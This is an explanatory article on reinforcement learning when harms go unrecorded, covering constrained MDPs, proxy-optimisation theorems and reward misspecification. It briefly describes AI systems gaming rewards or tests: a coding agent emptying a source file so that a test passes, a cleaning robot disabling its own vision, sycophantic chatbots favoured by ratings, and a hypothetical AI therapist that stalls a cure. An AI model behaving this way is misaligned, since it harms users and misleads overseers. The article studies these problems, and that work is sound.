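# Training AI systems when rewards are observed and harms are not

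## Rewards that are recorded and costs that are not

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that the reward tends to rise. Engineers use this method for robots, recommendation feeds, chatbots and programs that write software. The reward usually depends on something easy to record, such as a finished delivery, a minute of video watched or a test passed. Harm done along the way is often much harder to record, and many systems are trained without any information about it. Researchers study what these systems learn and what designers could use in place of the missing information.

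The standard example is a thought experiment in which a robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that the robot will probably knock the vase over if the reward covers only the box.

Video recommenders have the same problem at a much larger scale. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a YouTube recommender that picks candidate videos from about a million, and that YouTube judged by how long users spent watching. Watch time doesn't measure whether the videos left users better or worse off.

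A user asks a coding agent for a script that appends one file to another and renumbers the lines. Running the script twice should not merge the same content twice. The agent meets this requirement by emptying the source file after the merge. The task's test checks only the merged file, so it passes. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) can count the emptied file as a harm because it runs a second test that checks the source file. Most benchmarks for coding agents have no such check. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* that these benchmarks focus on whether the agent finished the task.

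### Policy, reward, cost and value

A *policy* is a rule for choosing the system's action in each situation, possibly at random. The *task reward* is the number the system is trained to increase, and it is always visible during training. A *cost* is harm that the system's behaviour causes, and an *unobserved cost* is one that the training signal never includes. *True value* is task reward minus cost, which is what the designer or the people affected care about. A *side effect* is any change to the world that the task did not call for. Some side effects are neutral or even welcome, so not every side effect is a cost.

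Suppose the robot earns 10 points for delivering the box and loses 1 for every step. The straight route, through the vase, takes 4 steps, and the detour takes 6. The task reward is then 6 for the straight route and 4 for the detour, so training favours the straight route. If breaking the vase does 5 points of harm, which the task reward leaves out, the true values are 1 and 4, and the detour is much better.

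When somebody does measure the cost, there is a textbook way to handle it. The *constrained Markov decision process*, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, keeps reward and cost as separate quantities and puts a ceiling on the cost:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

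Here π is the policy, s_t the situation at step t, a_t the action taken, r the task reward and c the cost. 𝔼 is an average over many runs, γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight, and d is the limit. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost is at most d.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a practical reason to keep rewards and harms in separate streams rather than subtract a penalty from the reward for each harm. An agent with a penalty of 100 for a collision may still collide if it expects to earn more than that elsewhere, or if someone has set the penalty on the wrong scale. By setting a limit on collisions instead, the designer can specify the desired result directly and let the training algorithm find the size of penalty that achieves it.

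It does so with a price, written λ. The system trains on r − λc, and after each round the algorithm updates the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \alpha\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)$$

where α is a step size and λ never drops below zero. Too much cost raises the price, and slack under the limit lowers it.

In this example, the vase robot has a cost limit d of 1 and a step size of 0.125, and there is no discounting. At λ = 0 it goes straight through the vase at a cost of 5, so λ rises by 0.125 × (5 − 1) = 0.5. The straight route now scores 6 − 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 and the detour still scores 4, so the robot takes the detour. Each detour has no cost and lowers λ by 0.125, and once λ is below 0.4 the straight route scores higher again. The next breakage raises λ from 0.375 to 0.875, and four detours bring it back to 0.375. This cycle repeats, so the robot breaks the vase in one run out of five, for an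 average cost of 1, which the limit permits. A designer who wants the vase left alone has to set d to 0.

### When the cost term is never seen

Every update in that calculation requires a measurement of J_C. Suppose the vase is worth as much as before, but no sensor or person reports whether it has been broken. The formula is still well defined, and some policies still meet the limit, but nobody can tell which ones. Leaving the field blank is unsafe if the software treats a blank as zero. The constraint then appears to be satisfied with room to spare, so λ falls to zero and the robot goes through the vase every time, with no violations recorded in the log.

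Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, assume a constrained Markov decision process in which the rewards are observable and the costs are not. Their learner instead gets demonstrations, which are records of an expert doing the task safely. They say such a learner can imitate the expert too closely and become too conservative to be much use, or it can move towards states with high expected reward without good evidence that they are safe. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, treat both the cost function and the limit on cost as unknown, and try to infer them by asking people to compare pairs of behaviours.

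Both papers use information from outside the reward as a *stand-in* for the missing cost signal. A stand-in can be a measurement, a prior belief about where harm lies, or a rule of caution. How good it can be depends a lot on why the cost was missing.

### Why a cost goes unseen

Often nobody measures the harm. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2021) give the example of a driverless car that passes its safety tests and then drives through puddles at speed, soaking pedestrians. Driving fast through puddles is optimal for travel time, and the car's model contains nothing about wet pedestrians. A designer who thought of puddles could add a penalty, but Amodei and colleagues worried that there are many such side effects, from shorted sockets to damaged walls, and that listing them all may be infeasible. In the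 handbook entry *Negative side effects*, Hernandez-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed and colleagues point out that many side effects are unknown during training, so no one can write them into the objective. Even known harms can be hard to measure. Li and colleagues mention uncomfortable driving manoeuvres, which are hard to quantify and depend on who is in the car.

Other harms are noticed, but by someone outside the training loop, or too late. When a coding agent submits a change to a shared project, a human reviewer usually has to read it before it goes in, but the time this takes has no effect on whether the agent's tests pass. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners with code-review experience, and 77.8% said that the number of changes needing review had grown since AI-written ones became common in their projects. These are self-reports, and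 some of the growth could come from projects getting busier. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company, compared AI-written changes with others by the same author in the same month, controlling for size, and found that the AI-written ones waited longer for review.

Harm can also go unrecorded because it is delayed. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) models a viewing habit as a stock that grows with watching and makes further watching more attractive. If that is roughly right, the watch time from a session is logged immediately, but some of the harm comes weeks later. Short randomized trials, the usual way to test a change to a feed, can end before such harm appears. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which reports a field experiment on a short-video platform, warns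 that brief trials can miss slower and more consequential effects that emerge as the recommender adapts.

Some harms are left out of a system's objective even though someone has already measured them. Air pollution data exist for city streets, but routing algorithms optimize travel time almost exclusively, according to *Modeling the Travel Time-Pollution Exposure Trade-off in Urban Route Choice* (2026). In New York City, the study found that the median "healthy" route cut a traveller's exposure by about 42% compared with the shortest path and took about 28% longer. Route planners mostly search for a route rather than learn from reward, but the omission works in the same way. Developers could correct it by adding the pollution data to the objective and deciding how much delay cleaner air is worth. That would not address other harms that routing leaves out. *Integrating ethical, societal and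 environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) describes navigation apps that send through traffic down residential streets, sometimes for a negligible saving of time, exposing residents to noise and creating danger outside schools. The apps have no data on these harms, so someone would first have to ask the residents about them.

### The 2016 statement and the neighbouring problems

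*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was an early statement of the side-effects problem in machine learning, though it credits an earlier informal discussion of "low impact agents". Amodei and colleagues argued that an objective covering one task in a large environment implicitly expresses indifference about everything else, so even a tiny gain on the task can justify major disruption. They suggested that the designer should have specified something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment", but nobody has spelled out those constraints. They also expected side effects to be bad on average, because the existing state of the world may already reflect what people want. One possible remedy they discussed was an impact penalty, a deduction from reward that grows with how much the system changes its surroundings. The paper proposed experiments but reported none,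 so it is better read as a research agenda than as evidence.

The same paper separated side effects from *reward hacking*, a distinction that is useful even though the two overlap. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines reward hacking as finding "an effective but unintended way to obtain reward", either because the reward is flawed or because the environment has bugs to exploit. Amodei and colleagues' example is a cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess, and so disables its own vision. Read broadly, the definition also covers the robot that knocks over the vase while moving a box, since no one intended that route either. But that robot does deliver the box, while the blinded robot leaves the office dirty. A better measure of cleanliness would therefore fix the blinded robot's behavior, but even a perfect measure of box delivery would not protect the vase.

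Accidents during exploration are a separate problem. A robot trying out ways to mop may push a wet mop into an electrical outlet because it has yet to learn what happens next. Work on safe exploration usually assumes that the cost is specified. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, the learner is given a cost function and a limit, but doesn't know how the world responds to its actions. It can learn this from experience, whereas further training does not reveal an unobserved cost. Amodei and colleagues stated explicitly that a wrong objective leads to harm even with perfect learning and infinite data.

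People also confuse missing signals with *sparse* ones. A chess program that is told only whether it won or lost gets little information, but that information measures the right thing. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) draws this distinction for rewards, using a corridor with a small coin near the agent and a large coin at the far end. The agent can see what a coin is worth only if it first pushes a button, which incurs a penalty. A common strategy is to assume that anything unverified is as good as possible. Here that strategy sends the agent to the near coin forever, because the agent never observes a value that would correct the assumption. Pushing the button solves this problem, whereas adding frequent, informative rewards along the corridor does not.

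A cost is unobserved, in the sense used for the vase and the feed, if no action available to the system reveals it. Rare cost labels are a much milder problem. In *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026), an expert goes through recorded runs and marks only the first unsafe step in each, if there is one. An algorithm can then spread this information over the neighbouring steps and train on the result.

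### Which side effects stay hidden

Saisubramanian and colleagues sort harmful side effects by seven properties, and a few of them bear directly on what a stand-in can achieve. *Severity* runs from mild to safety-critical. The authors conjecture that many side effects sit in the middle, bad enough to need attention and not bad enough to pull the product. A limit on average cost suits harms of that sort better than it suits rare disasters, since a very small chance of a fire can fit under the same average as a steady trickle of scratches. *Reversibility* asks whether anyone can undo the change: a painter can cover marks on a wall, and nobody can unbreak a vase. *Avoidability* asks whether the system could have done the task without the harm. If every road to the destination has puddles, the car can only trade speed against splashing, and someone has to say how much splashing is acceptable.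 (Frequency and randomness are on the list too, and mostly affect how much data a learner would need.)

The property called *exclusivity* explains much of why these harms last. Side effects that stop the system from finishing its task are easy to notice because they lower the task reward. Those that don't interfere with the task, such as the emptied source file, are harder to spot at design time.

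*Observability* needs the most care, because seeing an effect is easily confused with knowing that it is bad. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that a robot may register the scratch it has just made on a wall and still have no reason to avoid making another. The robot has fully observed the side effect but not the harm. More cameras on the vase robot would record the shards better, but the record would still lack the 5 that has to be subtracted from the reward.

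## Why reward data cannot reveal an unrecorded cost

Suppose a video feed can rank its posts by any of ten rules. Rule 1 earns a task reward of 1 point per session, rule 2 earns 2, and so on up to rule 10. One of the rules also does 10 points of unrecorded harm per session. The harmful rule is rule 10 in world A and rule 1 in world B.

| Rule | Task reward | True value in world A | True value in world B |
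|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −9 |
| 2 to 8 | 2 to 8 | 2 to 8 | 2 to 8 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The best choice is rule 9 in world A and rule 10 in world B. The reward logs are the same in both, because a session under rule 10 adds a 10 to the log whether or not it harmed anyone. A training algorithm chooses a policy from the logs, sometimes using random numbers, so with identical logs it picks each rule with the same probability in both worlds. If it reliably picks rule 10 in world B, where that is the best choice, it also reliably picks rule 10 in world A, where that is the worst of the ten.

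*Regret* is the gap between the true value of a choice and the best true value available in that world. Let p be the probability that the algorithm picks rule 10. Its expected regret is at least 9p in world A. In world B, it is at least 1 − p, because every other rule is worth at least one point less than rule 10. Both bounds equal 0.9 when p = 0.1, and any other p raises one of them, so every algorithm has an expected regret of at least 0.9 per session in at least one of the two worlds.

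The argument requires three premises. The cost never affects the logged reward, either in the same session or later. No other data that reach the algorithm depend on the cost. Nobody has ruled out either world beforehand. The argument doesn't depend on how good the algorithm is or how long the log is. A hidden cost is an identification problem, which persists however large the sample grows. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, distinguishes such problems from statistical imprecision, which comes from seeing only a sample.

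In the theory of *partial monitoring*, which studies repeated choices with incomplete feedback, such cases are called "hopeless" games. Piccolboni and Schindelhauer proved in 2001 that the worst-case regret in these games grows in proportion to the number of rounds, as *An Adaptive Algorithm for Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2012) recounts. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) gives the example of two actions with the same feedback. In an "easy" game, where the learner loses little by gathering information, a hundred times as many rounds multiply the total regret by about 10. In a "hard" game, where the learner loses more by gathering information, the factor is about 22, and in a hopeless game it is 100. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) likewise argue that an agent can't learn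 to avoid the worst action if it can never observe the rewards that would identify it as the worst.

Experiments help only if someone measures the right outcome. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) constructs two-action problems that all produce the same observational data. Every learner that relies on those data has a worst-case regret of at least 1/4, and a single informative intervention reduces it to zero. The feed has already run all ten rules, but each trial recorded only a reward. Someone would have to measure how viewers fared under rule 1 or rule 10 to tell world A from world B.

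Reward data cannot contradict the assumption that there is no hidden cost, so an algorithm that adopts this assumption as the simplest explanation of the logs will never find a reason in those data to drop it. Manski knows of no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and says that philosophers of science have not addressed whether choosing the simplest one leads to good decisions.

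### Caution without information

With only worlds A and B, rule 9 looks like a safe compromise because the example assumes that rules 2 to 9 are harmless. But the logs fit equally well with a world in which rule 9 has the cost, or one in which all ten rules do. Suppose the designer knows only that each rule's cost is between 0 and C.

A cautious designer might judge each rule by its worst case (*maximin*). This subtracts C from every rule's score, so rule 10 scores 10 − C, rule 9 scores 9 − C, and rule 10 still ranks first.

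A hard limit on cost can't single out the harmful rule either. If the limit is below C, any rule might exceed it, so a designer who wants a guarantee has to forbid all ten. If the limit is C or higher, all ten are allowed and rule 10 is selected again.

A Bayesian designer starts with a probability distribution over the possible costs. If every rule has the same expected cost, say 3, rule 10 scores 7 and rule 9 scores 6. If the designer's initial beliefs about costs are independent of rewards, the logged rewards don't change those beliefs and so can't correct the scores.

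Minimizing the worst regret does give a different answer. *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage* (2023), which applies this criterion to drug doses, explains the difference from maximin: regret compares an outcome with what was achievable in the same circumstances, so it avoids maximin's "ultra-pessimism". Suppose two rules earn equal rewards and one of them, nobody knows which, costs C. Either fixed choice risks a regret of C, while a coin flip has an expected regret of C/2 whichever rule is harmful. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives the general formula for two actions a and b. If M_a is the most by which a could turn out better than b, and M_b the most by which b could turn out better than a, the lowest achievable worst-case regret is

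$$\frac{M_a M_b}{M_a+M_b}$$

Without randomizing, it is the smaller of M_a and M_b. For rules 9 and 10 in worlds A and B, the two quantities are 9 and 1, which gives 0.9 again.

For all ten rules with C = 10, minimizing the worst regret means using rule 10 in 40% of sessions, rule 9 in 30%, rule 8 in 20% and rule 7 in 10%. The worst expected regret is then 7, compared with 9 for always using rule 10. If rule 10 is harmless and all the others cost 10, for instance, the mixture earns 9 on average and does 6 of harm, for a true value of 3 when 10 was available. Randomizing spreads the risk, but the shares depend only on the rewards and on C, and the sessions that get a harmful rule still get all of its harm. (Quantilizers, which pick at random from the best-scoring part of some existing behaviour, start from a belief that this behaviour is tolerable on average.)

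Even ruling out bad policies is difficult. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2023) studies choices between a new policy and the status quo when the data may not show which is better. It proves that in a broad class of these problems every decision rule is *admissible*, meaning that no alternative does at least as well in all circumstances and better in some. The feed has the same difficulty. Even always using rule 1 is the best choice if rule 1 is harmless and the other nine each cause a harm of 10.

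A stand-in therefore has to identify which actions are more likely to be harmful, or more harmful, than others, and the difference in expected cost has to be large enough to outweigh the difference in reward. If e₁₀ and e₄ are the expected costs of rules 10 and 4, a designer who maximizes expected true value prefers rule 4 only when e₁₀ − e₄ is more than 6. A vague warning that applies equally to every rule adds the same amount to both costs, so it doesn't affect the choice.

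### A safe fallback, and costs that rise with reward

Sometimes the designer knows that one action is safe. Suppose rule 4 shows posts in chronological order and is known to be harmless. Its worst case is now 4, while rule 10's is 10 − C, so maximin picks rule 4 whenever C is above 6, no matter how much reward data comes in. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove a result of this kind, that maximin preserves the status quo regardless of the data. If rule 10 is in fact harmless, the feed loses 6 points per session indefinitely.

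If rules 4 and 10 are the only options and C is 10, minimizing the worst expected regret means using rule 10 in 60% of sessions and rule 4 in 40%, and the worst expected regret is then 2.4. Both calculations rely on knowing from a source other than the reward log that rule 4 is safe. Long use alone doesn't show that a rule is safe, since its harm may have gone unmeasured for just as long.

The designer may also have reason to think harm rises with reward. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2019 internal Facebook analysis in which posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to count as low quality. It also quotes Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 statement that people engage more with content close to the limit of what is allowed, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it. The pattern isn't universal.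 Two studies found more low-quality content in chronological feeds than in engagement-based ones, though the engagement-based feeds in both also used quality measures.

If cost rises with reward, reward data carry some information about cost, but not enough to identify the best rule. When rule i earns a reward of i and costs i/2, rule 10 is the best, with a true value of 5. If the cost is i²/10 instead, rule 5 is the best, with a true value of 2.5, and rule 10 is worth 0. The designer needs to know whether cost eventually grows faster than reward. Assuming only that cost never falls as reward rises doesn't change the maximin choice, which is still rule 10, because a flat cost of C for every rule is consistent with that assumption.

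### When users leave

The premise most open to doubt is that the cost never affects the reward. People harmed by a product may stop using it, and a reward based on next year's visits would then reflect some of the harm. OpenAI uses a similar idea in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), saying that it tracks whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

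Experiments on advertising provide good evidence that costs can leak in this way. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with almost 35 million listeners to Pandora, a music service. For 21 months, Pandora gave randomly chosen groups different amounts of advertising, with the heaviest load more than twice the lightest. Listeners who heard more ads listened for fewer hours and were more likely to stop altogether. Their measured sensitivity to ads was three times what a month-long experiment would have found. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users, in which the effect on listening took more than a year to stabilize.

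The leak was therefore real but slow, and ordinary usage records would not have reliably revealed it. When Goli and colleagues applied standard methods for non-experimental data to the same question, some estimates had the wrong sign.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects several similar cases from feeds and search engines. Facebook removed some quality terms, such as the one that marks down clickbait, from the ranking formula for a random group of users. The group was more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, users at first put more effort into refining their queries, then gradually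 came back less often. In each case, a system would have learned the wrong lesson from the early numbers but could have learned the right one from the later numbers.

Such reversals seem to be uncommon. Sigerson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities, who largely agreed that short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs. The exceptions mostly involve content quality, pricing, and games that push players to spend money. In 200 Netflix experiments, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. This is less reassuring than it sounds because the long-run measures are business outcomes such as daily active users. Reversals would be rare if most product changes did little harm, but also if the harm rarely made people leave. Systematic public evidence is also scarce, and typical experiments last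 between three days and three months, so most would miss a decline as slow as Pandora's.

People keep using some products they would rather be without. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,000 US college students. TikTok users would pay an average of $55 to keep their own access for four weeks, but they would also pay an average of $24 to have TikTok switched off for everyone on their campus, including themselves. The most common reason they gave for using it was fear of missing out. The underlying research paper, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025), concludes that the platforms reduce welfare once harm to non-users is counted. Retention can stay high even when everyone would prefer the product gone, if other people's use makes it worse to be absent.

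Time spent is harder still to interpret. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models a user with a reflective side that decides when to stop and an impulsive side that may carry on anyway. If the impulsive side has a 90% chance of continuing to each further item, the session lasts nine more items on average after the reflective side wants to stop. A long session can mean that the user values the content or can't stop, and its length alone doesn't show which. Harm to outsiders may not show up in the data at all. When a navigation app fills a street with traffic, residents who don't use the app can't lower its usage by quitting.

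Some harms raise the measure that was supposed to reveal them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated flattering answers about 9% higher in quality, although those answers impaired their judgement. According to The Decoder's summary of New York Times reporting, a 2025 version of GPT-4o did best in randomized tests because users returned more often, although the team responsible for the model's tone warned about it.

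*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, twice. Those who used it more intensively at the first survey were more likely to still be using it at the second, and sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being. Someone looking only at retention data would have counted these users as a success. The survey can't establish that the chatbot caused the lower well-being, since people who are already lonely may both stay longer and feel worse.

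## When maximizing an incomplete reward does damage

In the example of the ten ranking rules, any rule could have caused the harm, and pursuing reward did not make the top rule a more likely cause. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) gives a general reason to suspect the top rule. People value many things, a reward includes only some of them, and resources are limited. A system that keeps raising the reward will eventually take resources from whatever the reward leaves out.

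The model describes the world by L *attributes*, which are quantities people want more of. True value rises with every attribute, but the task reward depends on only J of them, where J is smaller than L. Increasing any attribute uses more of a limited resource, which restricts the possible combinations. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The system moves between possible states until the reward is as high as it can go. The model allows any algorithm and any route to that point.

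### A feed with four attributes

The paper's example is a content recommender whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of these four attributes. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers reward only revenue and engagement quality.

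Suppose that every floor is zero and that the feed starts with revenue and quality at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, as a chronological feed might. The squares already add up to 100, so any gain for one attribute has to come from another. If the rewarded pair rise together and the other pair fall together, the feed goes through these states:

| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Task reward | True value |
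|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At the start, diversity falls only about a seventh as fast as revenue rises, so the trade is worthwhile. When all four attributes are at 5, diversity falls as fast as revenue rises. By the time revenue is at 7 and diversity at 1, diversity falls seven times as fast as revenue rises, and the system still makes the trade because the reward doesn't include diversity.

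An audit of the feed before the reward reached 10 would therefore have found true value rising too. Even at a reward of 12, the feed is much better than it was at the start. But true value falls at an increasing rate, by about 0.5 as the reward goes from 10 to 12, by about 3.5 as it goes from 12 to 14, and by another 1.9 over the last 0.14. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines *overoptimization* as the regime in which raising the reward lowers true value. Here it begins at a reward of 10, and it can't be detected from the reward alone.

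### Why unrewarded attributes fall to the floor

The swap that ruins the feed works in any world that fits the model. Suppose the system has settled on a state in which diversity is still above its floor. Lowering diversity slightly frees some of the resource, which the system can use to raise revenue. This increases the reward, so the earlier state did not maximize it. This is the proof of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1: if maximization settles on a final state, every attribute that the reward leaves out is at its floor.

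A floor may be tolerable, but Theorem 2 gives a condition under which the loss can be made as large as one likes. The condition is that for every level of true value u, however low, the set of possible states worth at least u is *compact*. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than u. If the condition holds, then for any incomplete reward and any u, a low enough floor on one neglected attribute guarantees that maximization ends at u or below. If it fails, this guarantee does not hold for at least one incomplete reward.

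The proof uses the same swap. Among the states worth at least u, one has the highest reward. From that state, the system can still lower the neglected attribute slightly and raise a rewarded one. This earns more reward than any state worth at least u, so a system that maximizes reward must end up in a state worth less than u.

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, examines these theorems and gives an example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. True value is x + y, only happiness earns reward, and the resource limit is

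$$2^x+2^y\le 20$$

If the floor for beauty is 0, happiness and true value both end at about 4.25. If the floor is −10, happiness ends at about 4.32 and true value at about −5.7. The system has given up ten more points of beauty for 0.07 of happiness, and a lower floor would make the loss larger. The feed can't collapse this way because pushing diversity below zero would use up the budget again, since the square of a negative number is positive.

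Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the true value gained per unit of resource spent on it. They also show that their condition holds in a common situation, where sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows. This result assumes that the attributes contribute separately to value and to resource use, and that an extra unit of any attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of the resource. Sensitivity falls when people care less and less about getting more of what they already have plenty of, or when each extra unit uses more of the resource than the last.

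### Changing the reward along the way

The same paper considers a setting where a person can replace the reward, or switch the system off, at regular intervals. This alone guarantees nothing, because the system could destroy an enormous amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue between two checks. In the worst case, the best policy is therefore to switch it off immediately.

The results improve if the system is *efficient*, meaning that it reduces a neglected attribute only to increase a rewarded one. The person can then reward the attributes with the highest sensitivities, and near the current state any rise in reward is also a rise in true value. In the feed, revenue and quality start with a sensitivity of 0.5 and the other two with about 0.07, so the designers' original choice was right at first. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and true value is at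 its maximum of 20, so the person should stop. The guarantee also requires that the system not change the world much between checks.

A stronger result requires the system to leave every unmentioned attribute exactly as it is, a condition that impact penalties are meant to approximate. If the person always rewards the most and the least sensitive attributes, the process converges to the best possible state. The feed could first trade diversity for revenue until both are at 5, while quality and well-being stay fixed, which brings true value to 18. Trading well-being for quality in the same way then brings it to 20.

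Neth objects that these methods assume the original problem is already solved. To know when well-being has become the scarce attribute, someone has to measure it and know how much it matters, and a person who could do that for every attribute would have little need for an incomplete reward. Neth proposes stopping when things get worse and then looking for a better reward. This requires knowing only whether true value is rising or falling, but early results can indicate the wrong direction, as they did when Facebook removed quality terms from some users' feeds. True value may also fall for reasons unrelated to the system.

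### Jobs with one measurable task

Economists had studied a similar problem in employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. Tests can measure basic skills, but a teacher should also encourage curiosity and higher-order thinking, which the authors assume nobody can measure. If the test scores contain no random noise, the best bonus per unit of measured teaching is

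$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

B₁ is the benefit of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the benefit of a little more effort on higher-order thinking. C₁₂ is how quickly the teacher's cost of further effort on one task rises with effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the cost of further effort on higher-order thinking rises with effort on that same task.

Suppose B₁, B₂ and C₂₂ all equal 1. The best bonus is 1 if the tasks don't affect each other (C₁₂ = 0), 0.5 if they compete (C₁₂ = 0.5), and 1.5 if they help each other (C₁₂ = −0.5). If they compete and the unmeasured task is three times as valuable (C₁₂ = 0.5, B₂ = 3), the best bonus is −0.5, so the school would do best to penalize good test results.

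The best bonus can also be zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a home contractor who can divide time freely between finishing punctually, which the owner can measure, and attention to detail, which the owner can't. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, any bonus for punctuality leads the contractor to put all their effort into finishing on time. A fixed wage is then best, even if the contractor doesn't mind financial risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence from the fast-food industry that fits their theory. Franchisees kept at least 90% of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no incentive pay. They explain that such pay would lead managers to neglect assets whose value is hard to measure.

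The fixed wage works only because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a bonus. A neural network with random weights won't do any, but one that has already learned to imitate competent people might. For such a network, the equivalent of a weaker incentive is to train it less on the reward, or to limit how far it moves from its earlier behaviour. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest that an employer can restrict the activities that compete with the unmeasured task, or put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another.

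### Rewards that contain mistakes

So far the reward has been accurate about the attributes it includes. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study a reward that gives some credit for a step towards a goal as well as for the goal itself. Their example has a waiting state worth 0, a stepping stone worth −1 per time step, and a goal worth a large amount M. An attempt to leave the waiting state succeeds with a small probability ε. From the stepping stone, the agent can stay or move to the goal, which leads straight back to the waiting state.

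Let M be 1,000 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves on averages about 9.8 points per time step. Suppose the reward mistakenly gives the stepping stone 50 points instead of −1. Staying there then earns 50 per step, while always moving on averages about 10.3, because a long wait follows every visit to the goal. An agent that maximizes this reward stays on the stepping stone forever, and its true average is −1, the lowest possible. Mistakenly giving the stepping stone 10 points, 1% of the goal's value, would have the same effect.

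The main theorem concerns a reward that mixes the true reward with the *value* of each state, meaning how much reward a person expects to follow from it. However small the share of value in the mixture, the agent does as badly as possible if M is large enough and ε small enough. The paper also shows how this mistake could arise. People comparing two steps often prefer the one with better prospects, but a common method of learning a reward from comparisons assumes they are judging only the steps themselves. With unlimited data on single steps, the method learns the value of each state and treats it as the reward. It can learn from the data that people accepted the stepping stone, but not that the stepping stone was undesirable in itself.

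The theorem covers only this three-state example, and the authors think their definition of mixing is probably too strict for real settings. But they cite an earlier experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung. They also imagine an AI therapist that keeps getting patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder to resist a compulsion for a minute but never builds up to a cure, which would end its supply of reward.

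Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* how accurate a reward has to be to rule out disaster. They call a reward *catastrophic* if pursuing it with ever more power drives true value to its lowest possible level. For example, a railway junction with two switches has four possible settings. People value three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a crash, at 0. A reward that matches the first three values but gives the crash 1.0 is right about three quarters of the settings, yet a system that maximizes it causes the crash.

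In a finite world where people consider no state perfect, a catastrophic reward can provably pass any accuracy test that allows even one wrong state. In a continuous world, such a reward can pass however strict the test is, because it can be almost right nearly everywhere and still have a narrow spike at the worst state.

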